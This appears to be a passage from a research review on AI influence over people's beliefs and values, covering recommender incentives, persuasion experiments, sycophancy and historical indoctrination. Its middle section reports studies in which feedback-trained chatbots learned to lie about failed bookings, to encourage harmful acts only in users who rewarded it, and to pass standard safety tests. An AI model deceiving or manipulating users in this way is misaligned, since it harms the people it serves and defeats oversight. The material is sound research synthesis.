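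These incentives can exist without having any effect. An algorithm that learns only from the immediate result of each choice may never learn that a choice now makes later ones easier. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the AI half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. They set the algorithm to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have learned to cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

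They then added an outer layer of training that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of learners, cooperation became common, although the rewards had not changed. Learners that had given up points earlier were doing better when the outer layer compared them, so it copied them. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, also cooperated persistently in three of five runs without any outer layer.

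The same thing happened on a toy news site with simulated readers. Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing a story increases readers' interest in its topic, and that readers come back less often if the top story doesn't interest them. Over 20 trials, adding the outer layer made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader within a few hundred steps, and sooner with the outer layer. The extra change in interests appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate.

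The experimenters built the drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real readers change. But it shows that engineers who only want better predictions can strengthen a system's incentive to change people without changing its goal. A remedy that moved learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier sacrifices, worked fairly well in the simple tests but not on the news site. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing the incentive to change people's preferences from rewarding a system for preserving them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because they don't want to prevent people from being persuaded by good arguments.

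Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a test for whether a recommender has learned to exploit its influence. The test compares the recommender with a version retrained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users prefer. If the original sometimes chooses differently from the retrained version, it is exploiting what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. This distinguishes a recommender whose choices depend on being able to change users' preferences from one that changes them only incidentally.

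Kasirzadeh and Evans also used simulated users in their own demonstration. A recommender chose 30 political articles in a row for each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on research suggesting that such exposure can polarise people, but described their version as greatly simplified.

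The recommender learned to polarise all the users except the centrist, four of the five. With the users on the left, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. This made them much keener on left-wing articles, which it could then offer them. By a rough estimate, showing the user above eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks, but if this pushes him all the way to the limit, the last 15 articles gain 5.25 clicks.

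Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that remedies for rigging transfer easily to this case. Several require that the user's hidden preferences not affect what the system later observes, but a recommender has to observe clicks to be useful. Another remedy scores the system against a model of what the user liked earlier. If someone became interested in politics on his own, that system would keep showing him what he used to like.

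However, high engagement doesn't prove that a system has changed anyone's preferences. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender for 150 users whose tastes never changed. Each user also had weaknesses for tricks such as cliff-hangers. A system that knew both the tastes and the weaknesses got people to finish its videos about 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. A system that always chose the video a user would most enjoy had a completion rate of about 46%, but its users scored about +3. A company that saw only the completion rates would choose the harmful system.

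### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Designers can reward influence more directly with language models, because users can rate each reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from models that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every setting. Other language models, not people, played the users and gave the ratings.

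In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do so. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

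Perhaps few real people would reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Someone who checked the chatbot's average behaviour would have found little wrong, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

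Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

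When Williams and colleagues had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of why the chatbot gave the advice. But the result suggests that inspectors who look for openly malicious reasoning could miss a system that has learned to manipulate people.

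These results are better evidence that feedback can reward manipulation than that it can change values. The drug user already wanted drugs, and the traveller with the false booking still wanted to go to New York. The person deciding whether to smoke comes closest to a change in values, but a change in her beliefs about smoking could explain her choice. Most of the conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became too unstable to show much. They didn't test whether a chatbot could gain by slowly changing someone over months.

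Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's judgements of its replies, can also produce flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how these judgements can bias the reward and cause the model's behaviour to drift, and warns that the resulting systems may reinforce users' misconceptions much as echo chambers do. The model adapts to the user's views, but constant agreement may also make the user harder to persuade of anything else.

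Companies also optimise chatbots to engage real people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing user engagement. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were. Models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes helped select training examples. In seven-day trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, and the largest gain was a 19.4% rise in engagement depth.

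A reward model trained on user traffic rated one version better more than 70% of the time, but engagement among real users fell. The team noticed and changed its annotation guidelines and training data for later versions. Such corrections keep a system from exploiting faults in its reward model, but they don't remove an incentive to influence users, because if users came to want more of the chatbot, the rise in engagement would count as a real improvement. Nie and colleagues measured how much people used the characters, but not whether using them changed what people valued.

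## What AI systems have been measured to do to beliefs and values

Simulated users can show how an AI system might gain by changing people, but measuring how much AI changes them requires experiments on real people. Researchers have now run such experiments on tens of thousands of people. The largest measured opinions on political issues, which are not the same as values.

Suppose a chatbot talks to a man about whether Britain should build more prisons. If he comes away thinking that prisons cut crime, his beliefs have changed. If he now supports building them, his attitude has changed, meaning his view for or against a particular thing. If he writes to his member of parliament about it, his behaviour has changed. A change in his values would go further. For example, he might come to want wrongdoers to suffer whether or not that cuts crime.

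Attitudes are easy to measure, because researchers can ask people to rate a statement before and after a conversation. But the ratings don't show whether a change in attitude came from new beliefs or new values.

### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured attitudes in 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants agreed with the position an average of 9.4 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

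The experimenters gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of moral values the listener already holds, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

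Training made a bigger difference. The experimenters built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. A government or campaign therefore doesn't need the largest models to change opinions.

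The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded people and the less accurate its claims tended to be. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under another prompt. But the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the experimenters told a different model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

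These results suggest that the models changed attitudes mostly by changing beliefs. If so, value extrapolation is fairly well suited to correcting their influence. But the main measure was agreement with a policy, so we can't confirm from these experiments that people's values stayed the same. A long stream of claims might also impress people who don't remember or believe any one of them. Moral reframing had little success, but this doesn't prove that values are hard to change, because moral reframing appeals to the values people already have.

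Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments had 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the experiments on political attitudes, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and concerned one of ten UK policies. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

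| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

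Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI lost its lead over them only when the experimenters made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

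Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. Their sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This makes it more plausible that some people formed their new attitudes from false information without noticing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. They gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or one of 18 canvassers try to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Donating real money is better evidence than a rating, though £1 is a small sum. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so people may have given more because they learned something about the charity, without caring any more about children.

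### How long the effects last

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. When the 2025 team contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In September 2026 the team that had tested the debaters and canvassers recontacted 2,782 of its participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

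These follow-ups used different models and instructions, so their results can't be combined into a single curve, but most of the effect of one conversation seems to disappear within a year. None of these experiments repeated the same argument to people every week, which is closer to what a company or government could do. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move someone 19 points, but if each one only renewed the effect of the last, the total would stay at 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

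### Flattery and moral judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how often AI models reassure people about their personal conduct. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. It included only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the eleven AI models tested told the writers that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

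The team then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a person's quarrel and an AI's reply, which either approved of what the person had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. They then answered as if they were that person. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Participants in both experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

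In the experiment with made-up quarrels, people who saw the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to make amends than those who saw the critical one. The differences were smaller when people discussed their own lives, at 1.04 and 0.49 points, but this is still a fairly large shift after one chat. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so they could be exposed to a lot of this influence.

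Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that didn't flatter, so part of the difference may have come from people becoming more self-critical after talking to the second. They measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. In a further analysis, the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. So the woman who shouted at her sister may value kindness as much as ever but not have thought about how her sister felt.

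Moral judgements are closer to a person's values than opinions about a tax, but they also depend on beliefs about what happened. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. But a person can change their stance on one case without changing the principles they use to judge it.

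### Handing moral judgements to a chatbot

In these experiments, researchers decided how the AI should try to influence people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for influence in ordinary use. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, covers about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, a chatbot service run by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations.

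Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They call a value judgement distorted if it doesn't reflect the person's own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might, under pressure in a conversation with an AI, come to accept that economic needs should override protecting it. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from reality distortion, such as being misled about the forest, and from action distortion, such as having an AI write a public comment that misstates one's position. They class a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues under action distortion because it found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in the finished text.

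A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured distortion *potential*. For value judgements, it measured how far users hand moral questions over to the AI, which could let the AI's values replace their own. The classifier's instructions include examples for each level of severity. Anthropic published the rates in a research summary.

| Severity | Example | Share of conversations |
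|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says it was | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | A user's parents want her to study engineering instead of art, and the AI says they are right and she should listen to them | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times, in different contexts, whether they are a good person | About 1 in 2,100 |

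Severe cases are rare, but there would be about 48,000 a day if people had 100 million AI conversations daily, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration. In a typical case, a user asks whether her partner is manipulative or whether she should leave, and the AI gives a confident judgement without asking what matters to her. Users mostly ask for these judgements and seldom argue with them.

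The classifier also has to recognise conversations in which people develop their values in an acceptable way. Under its instructions, the rating depends on how the conversation goes, not on whether the user ends up with good values. An AI gets a rating of "none" if it asks questions, offers several perspectives, suggests a way to think a problem through, or reassures someone in a crisis. If the user argues back, that counts as a sign she is working out her own position. The rating becomes more severe when the stakes are high, when the AI sounds certain, or when the user asks often and gives up her own judgement, for example by saying "Tell me what my values should be."

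These rules are sensible, but they miss some kinds of influence. An AI that only agrees with moral judgements the user has already made does not count as distorting those judgements, so the rules would exclude much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied. An AI could also lead someone to a conclusion by choosing which perspectives to mention, while still appearing to help her think. The rules may also flag a person who has sensibly decided to take advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not always harmful, but they also hold that people must discover their values for themselves. Not everyone would accept that standard for legitimate change.

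The individual ratings are also rough. In a test on 50 conversations, the classifier gave the same severity rating as a human 74% of the time across all its categories, and came within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level matter because the classifier found three times as many mild cases as moderate ones, and ten times as many moderate as severe. The rates are therefore better read as orders of magnitude.

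Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The action cases included people who sent messages the AI had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". They found no cases for value judgements, but this is very weak evidence that none exist, because they had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier for them. The method also depends on people expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed might feel no regret, like the altered Anna.

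### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up at a higher rate to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions, than to conversations in general. This fits the earlier experiments with simulated users, in which a chatbot learned harmful behaviour because the users rewarded that behaviour.

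Ratings were below average when people appeared to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. The paper also reports low ratings where value judgements appeared distorted. That result deserves little weight because it comes from the classifier that had no confirmed example.

The paper also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often replies encouraged people to hand over their judgement. Training on such scores may therefore neither reduce the problem much nor make it much worse.

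Over the year, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common among the rated conversations, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, such as relationships, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of the increase. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that AI was having a growing effect on anyone's values.

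### From opinions to values

The persuasion experiments are strong evidence that AI can change attitudes, because they were large and assigned people to conversations at random. They are weaker evidence about everyday life. Most participants were volunteers paid to finish a survey, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes having an AI argue with them about a policy, so the effects could be smaller outside the experiments. But the participants also had no history with the AI they talked to. A person who has confided in a chatbot for two years may give its opinions more weight, and the experiments can't measure how much more.

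All the attitude measurements rely on self-reports, and participants may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such guessing would be a poor explanation for an effect still detectable after five to ten months. Their argument is reasonable, and the donations support it, but people can report their attitudes sincerely and still not know whether their values have changed.

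Evidence on long-term use is even thinner. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one to the next. They mention two randomised trials of the psychological effects of sustained conversation with AI, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found lasting benefits to well-being. But someone's values can change considerably while her well-being stays the same, so this result doesn't show whether long-term use changes values.

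Together, the studies show that a single conversation can change what people think about a policy, how much they give to a charity and how they judge their own behaviour. None of them measured whether AI changes what people value for its own sake, so they don't show that it has or that it can't. The 13-point shift, for example, falls well short of showing that AI is rewriting human values.

### What a study of value change would have to measure

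Such a study would first have to record people's values across many situations. If a man wants harsher sentences after talking to an AI about prisons, only his attitude to sentencing may have changed. If he also becomes stricter with his children and less willing to forgive a friend, it seems more likely that his values have changed. Researchers could ask him to choose between conflicting goods, such as punishing a thief and getting the victim's money back, and include subjects he never discussed with the AI.

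Studies would also have to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs. One way is to give all participants the same accurate information at the end, including corrections of anything false the AI said, and then measure their views again. If the people who used the AI return to the views of those who didn't, the AI had probably changed their beliefs. If a difference remains, a change in values becomes more likely, though some people may not believe the corrections.

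People's values also change without AI, as they grow older, have children or lose jobs. The researchers would therefore have to assign people at random, perhaps to a year with an ordinary assistant, a year with one that gives facts but no moral verdicts, or a year with neither. They would need to measure values several times during the year and again some months after it ended, to see whether any effect had faded. They would also have to track who dropped out, since people who dislike what an assistant is doing to them may be the first to leave.

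Questionnaires alone would not be enough, because someone whose standards have changed may use the same scale differently. A woman who comes to expect more honesty of herself might rate herself as less honest than before, even though she now lies less. Researchers could check her answers against choices that require her to give up time or money, and ask people who know her whether she has changed. They could also record at the start which changes she would welcome and compare these with the changes she later approves of, although her earlier views need not be decisive.

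The study would have to be large. Even with 2,782 people, the estimate of AI's remaining effect on attitudes ranged from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and a slow change in values might be smaller. The study would also need a comparison group of people who rarely use AI. Such people are becoming harder to find, since hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, and those who remain may have had different values to begin with.

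## How states, companies and culture change the values of whole societies

No study has followed people through years of AI use to see whether their values change. But governments spent much of the twentieth century trying to change the values of entire populations, and researchers have since measured some of the results. Those results show roughly how much deliberate effort could achieve before AI, and what usually hindered it.

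### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, a 1943 lecture series, the writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power to remake itself is the power of some people to remake others. Each generation shapes the next through upbringing and the world it leaves behind. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it liked, all later generations would be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation would already have decided how those machines would be used. Even within the powerful generation, most people would have no say. Lewis expected a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, to rule billions.

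Teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would be different, partly because they would have the full power of the state and a psychology that worked. Plato and Locke had earlier made grand plans for bringing up children, and Lewis was grateful that mothers, nurses and the children themselves had been too stubborn to follow them.

He also thought that earlier teachers believed they were bound by the morality they taught. A father who taught his son to be honest believed that he ought to be honest too. The Conditioners would stand outside morality and decide what kind of conscience to produce. They couldn't rely on their own sense of duty to choose, because whether people should keep a sense of duty is one of the things they must decide. Lewis concluded that they would have only impulse left to act on.

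This last step is the weakest because it assumes that people can no longer be guided by values once they see them as natural phenomena they could alter. A mother who knows which hormones make her love her baby still gets up at night to feed it. The point about power doesn't depend on this step. Even if the Conditioners were kind and principled, later generations would live by values that a few strangers had picked for them, and an AI that extrapolated those generations' wishes would start from those values.

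Lewis also assumed a technique that nobody could resist. Whether any real government has had one is a factual question.

### What governments have achieved

The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which people end up in different groups for reasons that have little to do with their values. In Germany, for example, the positions of the occupying armies in 1945 and bargaining between the Allies determined which Germans would live under communism. Average incomes in the two halves had been almost identical before the war.

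Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. They used a large household survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. East Germans wanted more state provision than West Germans did, even though decades under an intrusive state could have put them off it. In 1997 they were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to say that the responsibility lay only or mostly with the state. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, income, education and occupation.

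The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under the regime longest. East Germans born in 1930 or earlier were 21 to 49 points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of the same age. Among those born after 1975, who spent only their childhood and early teens under communism, the gap was 3 to 11 points.

Some of the difference between East and West Germans has little to do with values. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the American economics research organisation NBER of an earlier draft, attributes about a third of the difference to the East having become poorer, which gave its people more to gain from redistribution. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, which could account for some of their support for the state.

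Migration may also explain part of the gap between East and West German views. Around 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if those who disliked state control were the keenest to leave, those who stayed would have favoured the state anyway. But individual East Germans moved toward Western views between 1997 and 2002, so the gap can't only reflect the fixed opinions of those who stayed.

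Over those five years the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this rate it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added answers from 2017 in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* and found that progress had slowed sharply. On care for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points and had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. Both projections are straight lines through a couple of surveys, and since the earlier one now looks much too optimistic, the later one doesn't deserve much trust either. A more informative result is that individual East Germans, on average, stopped moving toward Western views after 2002. Most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones.

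However, even among people born after reunification, those with East German parents favoured the state more than those with West German parents, wherever they lived. An AI that read the minds of Germans in 2017 would have found traces of the East German government, which had ceased to exist 27 years earlier, even in people who had never lived under it.

Schools are a more targeted tool than a whole economic system. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school politics textbooks with the open aim of shaping pupils' political views. Provinces switched in different years, and within each province, pupils who started high school a year apart could have entirely different books. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, allowing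 for differences between provinces and between year groups.

Students taught from the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of free markets and unrestricted democracy, as the government intended. The shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, which would move an average student past roughly four to eight others in a group of 100. The books had no clear effect on national identity, and views on protecting the environment moved, if anything, away from what the government wanted. Students invested less in stocks and bonds, but their political activity hardly changed.

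The survey took place in 2013, so it can't show whether the effects last for decades, although they were not limited to the students who had left school most recently. Fewer than one in five of the invited students responded, and Peking University students are not typical. Many of the changes were in students' beliefs, such as how common they thought bribery was, and were not clearly changes in values.

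Nazi schooling had effects that researchers could still detect half a century later. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. The share was 3.6% among people born outside the 1930s and 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in that decade, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. The 1930s group was also more anti-Semitic on average, by 0.35 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Hatred of Jews is closer to a value than an opinion about pensions is, though it also rests on false beliefs.

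Men born in the 1920s were an exception, with no increase in committed anti-Semitism. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical of them had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war, which would mean the surveys understate the effect.

This design is weaker than the Chinese one because there was no group of the same age that grew up in Germany without the Nazis. People born in the 1930s also shared a childhood of war and defeat. But the increase was largest in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914, and a shared wartime childhood doesn't obviously explain that. Differences in media exposure and in the strength of the local Nazi party mattered much less. Indoctrination seems to have worked best where it confirmed what children's families and neighbours already believed.

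People under these governments resisted conditioning much more than those ruled by Lewis's imagined Conditioners. East Germany controlled schools, the press and television for four decades, yet seven years after it collapsed, East and West Germans differed by only around 15 points on questions close to the core of its ideology. The Nazis made racial hatred a central aim of education, but only about one in ten of the people who had been children under them qualified as committed anti-Semites in old age. The effects may have been larger at the time and faded before anyone measured them. The values people did absorb have outlasted the governments that taught them.

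### What AI adds

Much of that resistance came from people the government could not replace or supervise. Textbooks reach children through teachers, who may skim a chapter they dislike. A girl who doubts a textbook's account of officials can't get an answer from the book, so she asks a friend or her grandmother. An AI tutor can answer her as often as she likes and do the same for every other child in the country, which would take more teachers than any ministry could hire. Experiments on political persuasion suggest the tutor would persuade her less by tailoring arguments to her personality than by always having another fact ready.

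AI would also make policy changes much faster. China's new textbooks took six years to reach nearly every province, partly because each province had to train its teachers first. If millions of people use one model, its owner can change its answers for all of them in an afternoon. The owner doesn't have to persuade teachers, so those who disagree can't slow the change down.

The change would also be harder to see. Cantoni and colleagues could compare the wording of the old and new textbooks, as could any parent who had both, but private conversations with an AI leave no common text to compare. A government could have a tutor praise obedience only to children who seem receptive, so a parent who tested the tutor might get balanced answers. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues was selective in a similar way, because it learned to encourage only the users who would reward it.

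These advantages matter most to small groups. Indoctrinating a generation used to take tens of thousands of willing teachers, journalists and officials, and a government that needs so many people has to keep them reasonably content. A few people who control a widely used model need far less cooperation. Employees can still leak what they are doing, and users can switch to a competitor, but switching helps only if users notice something is wrong and have an independent competitor available.

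Governments can also influence models they don't own. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and a government that controls its country's media controls a good deal of the text available in the local language. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied mainly China, found material from state-controlled media in text used to train language models. They showed that extra training on such material made a model's answers more favourable to China's government. They also found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

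The difference between languages could partly reflect what ordinary people write in Chinese, so the training experiment is better evidence that the media themselves had an effect. Neither result shows that the answers changed any reader's mind. But propaganda that people would distrust in a state newspaper may seem more credible coming from a foreign company's chatbot, and the company may not know that its chatbot is repeating propaganda.

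### Changes nobody intends

Companies often change what people value by selling them something new. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) argues that when a technology changes values, often nobody gives up the values they had. A teenager who discovered the internet in the 1990s might have come to prize open access and playful friendships with strangers, while his parents, who didn't understand computers, kept the values they already had. Nickel calls this emergent value change, and it often involves young people in situations with no real precedent. He argues that the usual account of technology and values is therefore too simple. In that account, most of society swaps one set of values for another, as when the contraceptive pill supposedly moved people from chastity to sexual freedom.

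Groups' values can also change in different directions. For many Black Americans, the pill arrived in a society that also forcibly sterilised people and stigmatised Black families for having children. Nickel argues that the change in their values therefore doesn't fit the familiar story of liberation.

These patterns would be easy to miss with AI. Researchers could find that adults' values had not changed after a year of using a chatbot, while those adults' children were growing up with values shaped by chatbots from the start.

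In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI might change culture far more deeply, and that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power. They point out that customs, stories and beliefs have always depended on people to pass them on. A custom that ruined its followers tended to lose them, so culture had to stay at least roughly compatible with human needs.

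AI could weaken this dependence in several steps:

1. AI becomes a cheap and skilful source of stories, music, advice and companionship.
2. People choose it for ordinary reasons such as price and convenience, and human creators find it harder to compete.
3. AI systems write, select and recommend a growing share of culture, and increasingly learn from one another's work.
4. Ideas can then spread with less help from people, so those that serve people badly meet less resistance. They may also change too quickly for people to judge them.
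5. People who grow up in this culture want different things from companies and governments, perhaps including a larger role for AI, which speeds up the earlier steps.

People who pass on stories also filter them. A bedtime story survives only if parents are willing to tell it, and a mother who finds its moral repulsive will change the ending or choose another story. Suppose instead that a smart speaker in the bedroom invents the stories and learns from which ones make children ask for more. The mother may be in another room, glad of the break, and the stories no longer have to get past her. New morals can then reach her children without her approving of them or being persuaded of them.

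Nobody has measured this chain as a whole, and its starting point is open to doubt. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, so a culture can do great harm even when it depends on people to pass it on. But the argument assumes only that human needs set some limit on how bad culture could get, and that AI would loosen that limit. People can refuse AI-made culture, and some will, but this may not be much protection, because each decision to accept it can be sensible on its own. One tired mother who uses the speaker does no harm to culture, but the filter disappears if nearly all mothers use it.

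Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture will drift away from human needs, and Tianyi Qiu and colleagues that it will stop changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs from their writing, repeats them to its users, and learns them again from what the users write next. People may take the model's answers as independent confirmation, although the answers partly repeat what they and others already thought.

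In a simplified version, people's estimates of some quantity range from 40 to 80 and average 60, while the true figure is 45. A model learns the average and gives everyone 60 as the answer. If each person moves their estimate halfway toward 60, the estimates then range from 50 to 70, and nobody has the right figure any more. After two more rounds they range from 57.5 to 62.5. Since nearly everyone now agrees, people have good reason to feel more confident, but no one has learned anything new about the quantity. With values there may be no true figure, but the minority views that might have started a moral reform would disappear in the same way.

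In the paper's mathematical model, people also receive fresh evidence of their own, which should help them correct mistakes. The group can still settle confidently on a false belief if people trust the AI enough and the AI relies enough on them. Simulations with language models playing the users produced a similar loss of variety. Qiu and colleagues also examined records of real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the diversity of concepts fell suddenly after new versions of the model came out, and that the falls lasted.

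This fits the hypothesis but is far from proving it. A new version might attract different users or encourage existing ones to use it for different tasks, which would also change what they write about. The concepts in chatbot conversations are at best a rough guide to what people value.

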